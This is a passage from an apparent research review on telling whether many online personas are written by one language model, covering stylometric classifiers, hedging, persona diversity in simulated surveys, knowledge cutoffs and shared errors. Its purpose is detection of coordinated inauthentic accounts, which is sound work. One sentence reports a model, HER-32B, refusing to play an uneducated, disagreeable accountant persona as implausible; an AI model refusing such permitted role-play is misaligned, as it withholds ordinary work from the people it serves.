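The signature also depends on how much freedom the model has, and the model has less when the prompt supplies most of the content. With a classifier trained on other sets of prompts, Modarres and colleagues identified the model behind 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of texts that combined given sources. A persona giving its opinion in a forum is closer to the arguments and advice.

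Short posts contain less evidence. Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the answers in full, removed their formatting and punctuation, and then tested how much text the classifier needed. It was right about 50% of the time when given whole answers and 22% to 27% when given 50 words.

*LLMpedia* (2026) examined the same question within single models by having each write encyclopedia articles on the same subjects under different political personas. The personas shared few three-word phrases (an overlap of 0.04 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1) but used function words, such as "of" and "but", in nearly identical proportions (a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98). *LLMpedia* interprets this as a stable model signature beneath the personas. However, any two English encyclopedia articles use function words in similar proportions, so the figure means little without the same comparison between different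 models. Personas changed the section headings more in some models than in others. GPT-5-mini used almost completely different headings for each persona in articles on its main topics, while Llama-3.3-70B reused nearly the same ones.

Signatures are harder to tell apart within a model family, whose members often share training data and methods. Sun and colleagues' classifier picked the right model from four sizes of Qwen2.5 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues scored 61% to 72% on pairs of Llama models when they combined all types of evidence, compared with 50% for guessing. An investigator may therefore be able to name the family with some confidence but not the exact model.

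### Hedges as a trait of their own

Hedging depends less on the topic than most vocabulary does, so a nurse and a crypto trader can both write "it could be argued".

Researchers often count hedges with a word list. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "could", "perhaps", "probably", "seems" and "unclear". The software ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "never" comes within the three words before it. In "The fee might fall, but that was never likely", it would count "might" and ignore "likely", giving one hedge in nine words.

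Models appear to hedge more than people do. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) measured "performed hesitancy", which it distinguishes from genuine signs of uncertainty. The density of performed hesitancy markers was 0.114 in AI text, 0.057 in text by human experts and 0.058 in text by other people. Since the two human groups were almost the same, lack of expertise does not explain the difference. These markers help to separate AI text from human text, but if most models hedge this much, the markers won't show which model wrote a post.

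Models can also be regular in how they hedge. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) tested how models express uncertainty and at first told them to use at most one marker per sentence. Without that limit, most models still used about one. People might do the same under similar instructions, so this regularity is only a possible signature. It would help link personas only if hedging varies less between them than between real people. This is part of the wider question of persona collapse, which Xiao and colleagues studied.

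The choice of hedge can reveal more about the model than the number of hedges. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) recounts earlier work in which GPT-5.2 repeated the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost without variation in political analyses. The word list above would miss this phrase, but a classifier trained on whole texts can detect it.

Dietrich tested whether such habits identify a model when every model has the same role. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 political statements five times under the same instructions. Dietrich trained a small language model to assign each analysis to one of these four models or to an "unknown" category, which contained analyses by Qwen and Llama models. Dietrich then tested it on analyses of 24 new statements.

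Dietrich reports an F1 score of 0.978, averaged over the five categories, where 1 is perfect. For each category, F1 combines the share of texts given that label that actually belong to the category with the share of the category's texts that receive the label. Claude and Mistral scored 1.000, GPT-5.2 scored 0.996 and Gemini was lowest at 0.945. Dietrich suggests that Gemini's style changes more with the topic.

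The training labels for the four named models came from Claude, which had guessed the author of each text after seeing some labelled examples. The classifier therefore learned to reproduce Claude's judgement, including its judgement of its own writing. This weakness probably had little effect on the score, since Claude's labels were 99.6% accurate. The "unknown" category is a bigger problem because the training data included examples of it, so the test does not show that the classifier would recognise a model it had never encountered. Dietrich also generated all the texts at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely wording and may have made the signatures clearer than they would be in more varied output.

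The experiment shows that models still differ when they are given the same role. It used only one role, so it does not compare the model's influence with the persona's. "Not verifiable as stated" also suits an analyst much better than an angry father, so the phrase might never appear in the father's posts.

### New versions and unknown models

A signature stays useful only if it survives updates to the model. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to identify only the model family, using one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on three later versions of each. The versions ran from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, and from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. The test included some of the strongest models in any of these experiments.

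Ko and colleagues compared existing methods, including Sun and colleagues' classifier, with a new one called ATLAS. Most earlier methods learn to predict the family directly from the text. ATLAS instead adapts a language model to each family's writing and checks which adapted version gives the text the highest probability. At each token $y_t$, family $k$ receives the score

$$r_{k,t}=\prod_{j\neq k}\min\left(\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)},\,1\right)$$

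where $p_k$ is the probability under the version adapted to family $k$, given the text so far. With two families, if the GPT version gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the Claude version gives it 0.1, GPT scores 1 and Claude scores 0.5. ATLAS averages these scores over the text, along with three softened versions of them. No score can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so one very unusual token cannot decide the result.

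| Test | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Same versions, same kinds of text | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text and a persona prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| All of these changes together | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The second row suggests that signatures in frontier models survive a persona prompt. But the personas were only "a patent specialist" and "a member of an online Q&A community", with no biography or sample posts, and each was used for a single kind of text. A test of frontier models with detailed human personas, rotated as in Roytburg and Ippolito's experiment, would match the forty accounts more closely.

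New model versions lowered accuracy more than new subjects and personas did together. Accuracy generally fell further as the versions became more distant from the one in the training data. The errors tended toward Claude, to which ATLAS attributed 32.5% of texts from newer Gemini versions and 13.7% of those from newer GPT versions. A list of phrases from GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to GPT-5.6, and an investigator needs recent samples from each candidate model.

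The investigator's list of candidates also needs to include the true author, because almost all these classifiers choose from a closed list and name a model on it even when the true author is missing. Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini alone and gave it texts from other developers' models. It attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. They were measuring resemblance, which can arise when developers train one model on another's output, although nobody has established that this happened here. ATLAS can reject a text when none of the three adapted versions predicts it better than the original language model does, but it rejected only 0.1% of the texts from each of these two models. If DeepSeek had written the forty accounts' posts, an investigator using this detector would probably have attributed them to GPT.

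## Whether the personas differ in opinion and personality as people do

The opinions that the forty accounts express might also reveal a shared model, even when the wording does not. Personas and real people can take the same surveys and personality tests, so researchers can compare how much the members of each group agree with one another.

### A personality test for 1,144 personas

Xiao and colleagues sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, income, hobbies, political ideology and personality. They discarded incomplete or contradictory profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant, which left 1,144 personas. Eight models, most with 4 to 32 billion weights, then played every persona in three tasks:

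- a personality test of 44 statements, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly);
- 131 moral dilemmas, in which the persona judged as an outsider whether the person telling the story or the others in it were wrong;
- three self-introductions in the persona's own words.

For the personality test, the researchers also had the answers of 2,058 people in the United States.

Each set of 44 answers can be treated as a point in 44-dimensional space, so the 1,144 personas form one cloud of points and the people form another. Xiao and colleagues compared the two clouds in three ways.

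Coverage is the share of people who have at least one persona close to them. The software draws a sphere around each person, just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours, and counts the spheres that contain at least one persona.

To measure clustering, the software picks random locations in the region that the personas occupy and measures the distance from each to the nearest persona. It also picks random personas and measures the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. The score is the first total divided by the sum of both. Points scattered at random score about 0.5. If the personas form tight clumps, most random locations fall in the empty space between the clumps, which raises the score. For example, if the average distance were 9 from a random location to the nearest persona and 1 from a persona to its nearest neighbour, the score would be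 0.9.

Local dimension is the number of independent ways in which similar personas differ. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within that radius. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and in $d$ dimensions it grows by a factor of $2^d$. The software estimates $d$ from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius.

| Measure | People | Seven of the models | MiniMax-M2-Her |
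|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.16 to 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Clustering | 0.57 | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Local dimension | 14.4 | 4.6 to 7.3 | 22.3 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.69 | 1.36 to 3.58 | 4.49 |

People score 1.00 on coverage by definition, because every person's sphere contains other people. A second sample of people would probably score somewhat lower. The other differences are harder to dismiss. Personas from seven models formed tighter clumps than people do and differed in about half as many ways or fewer. Personas from MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, were evenly spread and differed in many ways, but hardly any resembled a real person, so one measure of variety isn't enough.

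Part of the clustering may come from how the researchers built the personas. The profiles set each of five personality traits at low, neutral or high, whereas people differ by degrees. A model that followed the profiles and added nothing else would produce up to 243 clusters that vary along five dimensions, and most of the models had a local dimension close to five. If that explanation is right, the models varied the traits listed in the profiles but didn't add other quirks.

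As Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, coverage and local dimension rose only slightly and the clustering got worse.

### How many answers are in use

The last row of the table measures how many of the five possible answers a population really uses. If $p_c$ is the share of personas that choose answer $c$, the effective number of answers is

$$E=\frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

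$E$ is 5 if all five answers are equally common and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. Suppose 80% of personas choose "agree a little", 10% choose "neither" and 10% choose "disagree a little". The squares of these shares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.66, so $E$ is about 1.5, even though the personas give three different answers.

CoSER-Llama-8B, another role-play model, had the lowest value on the personality test, 1.36. It never answered 2 or 4, and 84% of its answers were 3. On the moral dilemmas, however, it used more of the scale than any other model, with an effective number of 4.27. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, had the best coverage of human personalities, but its effective number on the dilemmas was 1.20, and all 1,144 personas gave the same answer on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model's personas will agree on one kind of question because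 they agree on another.

### Traits that the models dropped or exaggerated

A persona's assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in its moral judgements, averaged over the dilemmas, whichever model played the personas. This may not be a failure to imitate people, because politics might also explain very little when real people judge a stranger's quarrel. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these dilemmas for comparison.

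Personality traits were exaggerated instead. In most of the models, personas assigned a high level of a trait reliably scored above those assigned a low level, with a rank correlation above 0.9 between the assigned level and the score. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap between the high and low groups with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In these models, $d$ ranged from 7.7 to 13.7. Human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5, and psychologists call a value of 2 "huge".

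That human benchmark is not quite fair, because it comes from groups such as men and women, which are not defined by personality. If we sorted people by their score on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a $d$ of about 4. The models still produced much larger differences. Less faithful models did not solve the problem, since MiniMax-M2-Her had a $d$ of only 1.1 but mostly did not express the assigned traits.

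Training a model to play characters also narrowed the population. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when developers fine-tuned a Llama model on literary characters. In a similar series of models based on Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after fine-tuning and to 0.38 in a version that also had reinforcement learning. The starting models had already been through post-training, which also narrows output, so these drops reflect only the extra training.

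On average, 89% of the freely written self-introductions stated the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% stated age and 23% social class. The software searched for keywords, so it would miss social class when a persona implied it by describing a job or a neighbourhood.

Xiao and colleagues also counted uses of 14 hedges, such as "maybe" and "I think". Differences between personas accounted for 15% to 41% of the variation in hedging, depending on the model, and differences among the three introductions by the same persona accounted for the rest. Assigning a new persona therefore changes hedging less than asking the model to write again as the same persona. These percentages don't show that the personas hedge more alike than people would, because real people's hedging also varies between texts and no people wrote introductions for this study.

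The model HER-32B refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education, partly on the grounds that this personality was a poor fit for a stable accounting career. Such refusals narrow the population before any persona answers a question, because the operator gets only the personas that the model treats as plausible.

### Simulated survey respondents

Social scientists had noticed the missing variety in personas before Xiao and colleagues named it. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), they found that the models' opinions were closer to those of some groups than others, so the models did not represent the population neutrally.

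Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate each persona's warmth towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. But the ratings varied less than people's did, and the links between personal characteristics and opinions often differed from the real ones and were sometimes reversed.

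Newer models still tend to predict people's average answers well but underestimate how much their answers vary. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) predicted answers to 22 survey questions before people had answered them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the average answer was only 0.06, but the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did. After fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey, the model could predict which questions would divide people most, but it still underestimated how much they would disagree. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which used Lithuanian psychological questionnaires, likewise found that synthetic respondents were too coherent and varied too little.

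Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that simulated societies with language models and found that fewer than half measured how much the simulated behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation than in people. In one number-choosing task, both GPT-4 and people favoured 33, 50 and 66, but GPT-4 chose the numbers in between much less often.

In the most recent of these studies, the personas' answers varied too little and were also too orderly. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave each persona the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real respondent, then asked it the questions that respondent had answered. The table shows their results for a survey of opinions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 means the same as in people, and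 the last column shows how much two samples of people differed across the study's three surveys.

| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol | Second human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
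| Variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

A real Republican may want less financial regulation and more spending on infrastructure. The simulated Republicans mostly took the party's position on every issue, so one opinion predicted the rest well.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the frontier model among the three, had the most extreme result on every measure. The procedure may explain part of this. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one response, so it had more opportunity to keep the answers consistent than the other two models, which answered each question separately. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that more capable models have solved the problem.

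Party explained far too much in this study, while political ideology explained almost nothing in the moral dilemmas. The likely reason is that training text contains countless statements about what Republicans think of taxes but very few about how they judge a quarrel between flatmates, so a persona's politics dominate its answer when the model has a stereotype to apply and have little effect otherwise. On many issues, party affects real people's opinions without fully determining them.

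### Why the answers bunch

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) considers two explanations for the missing variety. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people repeat without reflection.

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, found that the direction of models' errors changed unpredictably between topics, a pattern they call "machine bias". Training text that overrepresents some people's opinions may contribute, but it doesn't explain such errors well, because one might expect it to make a model lean towards the same group on topic after topic.

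Li and colleagues favour the other explanation, that training rewards a model for giving the most common answer. Suppose a share $p_i$ of a group holds opinion $i$, and the model gives that opinion with probability $q_i$. The chance that its answer matches a random member of the group is

$$U=\sum_i p_i q_i\le p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common opinion. The model reaches this maximum only by always giving that opinion (or by choosing among the leaders, if there is a tie). If 60% of retired nurses oppose a fee and 40% support it, a model that reproduces the split matches a random nurse 52% of the time. A model that always opposes the fee matches 60% of the time.

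This argument doesn't work for basic next-token prediction, although Li and colleagues apply it there. That training minimises the log loss, $-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$, rather than counting matches, and the loss is lowest when $q_i=p_i$ for every opinion. With the nurses, reproducing the split gives a loss of 0.67, while opposing the fee 99% of the time gives 1.85, because each supporter adds a large loss. A well-trained base model should therefore learn the split. The argument fits later training much better if that training rewards whichever answer is most often right or most popular. Li and colleagues tested only chat models, so their data can't separate the effects of the two stages.

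Their data do show how strongly the personas' answers cluster. They gave GPT-4 and three Llama models 395 personas, each a different combination of sex, race, education and religion, and asked about abortion and unauthorised immigration. On abortion, one answer had more than 95% support in 40% of the matching human groups, compared with 80% of the personas for both GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, the figure was 30% for the human groups and close to 100% for three of the four models.

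The human figures probably overstate how much people agree. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, or 16 per group on average, and a group with one member is always unanimous. Larger groups would show more disagreement, so the true gap between models and people is probably wider.

Adding religion to the personas also shifted GPT-4's answers overall. When the personas had only a sex, race and education, its most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When they also had a religion, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In the survey, half of the respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second.

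### When the persona explains almost everything

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) obtained a result that seems to contradict all this. They told seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits, and also ran the models with no persona. In 3,473 conversations, the models described a working day and completed a 12-item self-report questionnaire on ADHD symptoms. Three language models then rated the descriptions without seeing the instructions, and their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20.

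The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5% in the ratings, while the choice of model explained 0.3% and 2.6%, respectively. These figures suggest that a persona can almost completely hide which model is using it.

However, the questionnaire measured the one trait that the prompt specified, and the researchers chose levels that were far apart. On a scale from 0 to 36, the low, moderate and high personas averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. The share of variance that a persona explains depends on the gaps between these averages. If the gaps had been a tenth as large, with the same scatter around the averages, the persona would have explained only about 14%. Forty ordinary personas may differ only slightly on most traits, and the model's share would then be much larger.

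The study's instruction for moderate personas left room for interpretation, and the two models applied it differently. Raters gave Claude's descriptions of these personas an average score of 10.0 and GPT-5.1's an average of 18.6. Scores for moderate personas also varied more between runs than scores for low or high ones.

The results of Xiao and colleagues fit the same explanation. Their models followed assigned traits closely, and even exaggerated them, but varied little in other ways. Both findings can hold because a persona prompt controls the traits it names and the model's defaults fill in the rest. If the forty biographies include ADHD, the accounts will differ clearly in how they describe it, but an investigator can't infer from this whether they also differ on subjects the biographies never mention.

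Even an instructed trait may fade over a long conversation while the model continues to report it. Ratings of how strongly the high personas showed the trait fell by 3.5 points between the sixth and eighteenth turns, but their questionnaire scores hardly changed. An account that posts for months might drift in the same way, although nobody measured that here.

### What a detector could use

The survey results suggest two signs that one model wrote for a set of accounts. Accounts with similar biographies should disagree less than real people would, and accounts with different biographies should differ in stereotyped ways.

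Suppose ten accounts claim to belong to retired nurses, and real retired nurses split 70 to 30 on some question. Ten independent nurses would all take the majority side 2.8% of the time. If a model gives each persona a 97% chance of taking that side, all ten do so 74% of the time. Such agreement is 26 times as likely under the model, so even a single question can give strong evidence that the model generated the personas.

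The calculation assumes that real nurses form their opinions independently, but members of the same Facebook group do not. The operator may also have told all ten accounts what to think, in which case their agreement would be a sign of coordination but not of a shared model. Opinions that the operator had no reason to specify are therefore more informative. If the campaign is about parking fees, agreement about the fees is uninformative, but the ten accounts might also agree about a television series and the best age to retire.

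A detector could also use the correlation between issues. If accounts' views on taxes predict their views on veterans' care much better than they do among real people of the same party, a model may have filled in both from the party label. But a detector calibrated on ordinary survey respondents would tend to flag committed activists. As Bang and colleagues point out, political scientists have long found that consistent ideology is mostly a trait of people who follow politics closely. Those people probably also post about it most.

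Operators can reduce both signs. When Bang and colleagues designed personas with stable individual departures from the party line, the personas' answers had much more realistic correlations. The errors were still larger than those between two samples of people, and the frontier model improved only partly.

Researchers looking for AI use in real surveys have so far relied mostly on other evidence. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people through two crowdsourcing platforms for a survey about drones and privacy. They identified suspected AI answers mainly by behaviour such as copying and pasting, and had no proof of who had used AI. The suspected answers were longer and more detailed than the rest, and showed distinctive patterns on simple attention checks. Xu and Malkin also cite a 2025 study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, in which 34% of participants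 in an online survey said they had used AI, and AI answers varied less than human ones. A lack of variety could therefore come from unconnected people asking a model the same question, and not only from a single operator.

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) looked for a lack of variety within a single respondent's answers. They had a model imitate individual people from three surveys that predate modern chatbots. Existing detectors of AI text did little better than chance on these imitations, with an average AUC of 0.61 for the best detector in each test. A detector that used patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as how much they varied in length, averaged 0.75. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of people, it caught 28% of the imitations, compared with 12% for the best text detectors. It did not use the respondents'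 opinions, so whether a lack of disagreement among the imitations would help catch more of them is still untested.

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) comes closest to proposing such a test. It recommends that survey researchers treat excessive uniformity on difficult reasoning problems, rather than in opinions, as a possible sign of AI. In its experiments, personas from different backgrounds expressed plausibly different preferences, which would help them pass ordinary checks. But on questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, the personas no longer differed as people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5's poorer personas even outperformed its richer ones, the reverse of real test results.

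## Shared knowledge cutoffs and shared mistakes

The SAT results concern what personas know and can do, and an operator has less control over that than over their opinions. A biography can make the nurse oppose parking fees, but it can't add an event to the model's training data or delete a fact from its weights.

### Why forty personas miss the same news

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so they contain no information about later events. The forty accounts use the same weights, so they have the same knowledge cutoff. If Leeds City Council changed its leader after that date, the nurse, the trader and the angry father might all name the previous one, unless the operator's prompt or a web search supplied the new name.

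Developers usually state the cutoff as one date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished this reported cutoff from an effective cutoff, which can differ for each source in the training data. They measured how well models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023, and treated the month a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For the RedPajama model, this fell in 2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

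Cheng and colleagues found that new web crawls contain many old pages, and that deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly. Old versions of a page can therefore outnumber the latest one.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) later measured cutoffs in *LLMLagBench* by asking each model 1,713 questions about news events and looking for dates after which the answers became abruptly worse. Answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got worse after September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's output gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, a partial one in February 2023 and a near-total one in December 2024, perhaps because its developer added more recent data in a later stage of training.

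In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did the same for current models, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts. They dated the boundary to the first month in which accuracy had fallen to the low level seen in later months.

| Model | Official cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
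| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none listed | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none listed | March 2026 |

Four models from three companies have the same knowledge cutoff, June 2026, so a detector can use a cutoff to rule models out but not to identify one. Cutoffs are also gradual and vary by topic. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its cutoff. Its cutoff was March 2026 for market movements but August for economic policy.

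A model's knowledge can be more out of date on some subjects than on others, and this unevenness might be more useful to an investigator than the cutoff date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested two small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts whose correct answer changes over time. Some answers were right for 2023, around the models' cutoff, and others were years out of date. Two models with the same cutoff may well be out of date on different subjects, so several accounts that were all behind on the same five subjects could be better evidence of a shared model than a shared cutoff alone.

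None of these studies gave the models personas. A persona's biography presumably can't give the model knowledge of an event it never learned about. But a persona might change whether the model admits ignorance or guesses, and researchers do not seem to have tested that.

In ordinary posts, silence about an event is weak evidence, because most people never mention most events. An account that confidently names the wrong council leader is better evidence than one that says nothing about the council. The investigator also has to choose an event that the model could not have known about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends using the model's release date as the upper limit.

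Live web search removes much of the remaining evidence. A model that reads current pages before it writes would find the new leader's name for the nurse. But the model has to recognise that it needs to search, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that models may miss this when a question implicitly depends on the date. They asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. It applied older US limits and did not mention a stricter EU limit from February 2024. The angry father might likewise look up today's parking fee but describe last year's appeals procedure from memory. Old rules and prices may therefore remain useful clues after headlines no longer are, though plenty of real people have out-of-date information too.

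### Personas that know too much

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models could not remove knowledge from their forecasts by pretending not to have it. The models forecast events from before their cutoff while pretending not to know the outcomes, and then forecast later events. The paper used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models scored 0.24 on the later events, about the same as people, but 0.11 on the earlier ones.

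Characters in role-play show the same failure. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters, and asked about things those characters could not know, such as modern inventions. A yes-or-no question tested whether the model recognised that the character could not know the answer, and a factual question with "I cannot answer" as an option tested whether the model declined to answer. GPT-4o recognised the limit 91% of the time but declined to answer 19% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, at 94% and 64%, and GPT-5.5 scored 87% and 45%.

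Few operators will create a persona like a medieval monk, but ordinary personas also know too much. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated ten-year-olds with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. The pupils answered 69% of questions correctly. Six models told to answer as a typical pupil, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 96% and 98.5%. The most capable models were the least realistic, and random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by restricting how much of the text the model could use, which suggests that the problem was relying on the instruction alone.

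Simulated adults also make fewer mistakes than real ones. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated respondents to a retirement survey calculated two years of compound interest. Those given only a demographic profile nearly always gave the correct answer, €2,420, while real people gave a range of answers and some said they didn't know. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that even base models struggle to "unknow" things, although they reproduce many typical human errors at a lower rate than people.

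A persona can also reveal information from its prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which the prompt contained something the character could not perceive, such as where two mechanics had hidden a mirror. Each scene had a second version with a different object and place. Zhang counted how often replies named the hidden fact from their own scene, then subtracted how often they named the one from the other version, to correct for lucky guesses. Across 11 open-weight models, replies used speech the character could not hear at a rate 72 percentage points above guessing. The rate was 67 points above guessing for speech in a language the character did not understand.

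Five of the six proprietary models stayed at 9 points or below, so the failure isn't inevitable. But it depended heavily on how the prompt presented the scene. A different format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points.

This kind of leak could matter more to an investigator than a cutoff, because it would point to a common operator, while a cutoff points at most to a model. For example, if the operator's prompt describes the whole campaign to every persona, the nurse might mention something that only the trader's account had learned in a private message. But Zhang tested fictional characters, and it is unknown whether personas on social media make such slips.

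### Personas that know too little

A model may never have read the local details that a longtime Leeds resident knows, such as which car park floods or what people call the roundabout by the hospital. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), 230 people chatted with partners who might be human or AI and judged whether each one was local. They usually judged the AI partners to be nonlocal, citing vague descriptions of places, shallow emotion and a lack of personal memories.

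Participants were much better at recognising real locals than real nonlocals. A vague answer about the roundabout may therefore show that an account's owner is not from Leeds, but a person who lied about their home town would answer just as vaguely. The evidence would be stronger if several accounts gave the same wrong nickname for the roundabout.

### Why a shared rare error is strong evidence

Suppose 1% of people who write about a parking scheme give the same wrong starting date. Two independent writers will both give that date in 1 of 10,000 pairs (0.01 × 0.01). If a model gives that same date 60% of the time, two of its personas will both give it in 36% of pairs. The shared error is then 3,600 times as likely when the model writes for both accounts as when two independent people do.

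A shared answer is more informative when few real people would give it. If 90% of people and 99% of a model's personas answer a question correctly, two people are both right 81% of the time and two personas 98% of the time, so a shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely from two personas as from two people. Being wrong matters only because any particular error is usually rare. A common mistake, such as forgetting to compound the interest, is weak evidence. A correct answer can also be informative if it is rare among real people, as when a persona of a ten-year-old never misreads a text.

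As with the nurses' opinions, people's errors may not be independent. If the council printed the wrong date on a leaflet, hundreds of residents may repeat it. The figure of 3,600 also assumes the investigator had this error in mind beforehand. Forty accounts form 780 pairs, so if they belong to forty unrelated people who each have a 1% chance of making a given error, an average of 0.078 pairs will match on it. An investigator who checks a hundred such errors should expect about eight matches by chance. Several shared errors between the same two accounts are much harder to explain as coincidence.

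### Errors that different models share

A shared error identifies a particular model only if other models don't make it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with three datasets:

- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face;
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard;
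- ratings by 20 models of how well 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions matched.

When two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On Helm, where each question had three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, averaged across all pairs of models, compared with 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. In the CV task, the models' departures from human ratings were also correlated.

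On the two leaderboards, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline, because exam writers include tempting wrong options and people fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people who had failed the same questions. Even so, the overlap makes an error weaker evidence for any one model. In the parking example, suppose a rival model gives the same wrong date 30% of the time. Two accounts run by the first model are then only four times as likely to share the error as two run by the rival ($0.36/0.09$). The error would still suggest that a machine was involved.

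Invented details could be more distinctive than exam answers, since a model that makes up a fact has no list of options to choose from. This may not hold for open-ended ideas, because Jiang and colleagues found that different models produce similar ones.

### Invented references, default names and favourite numbers

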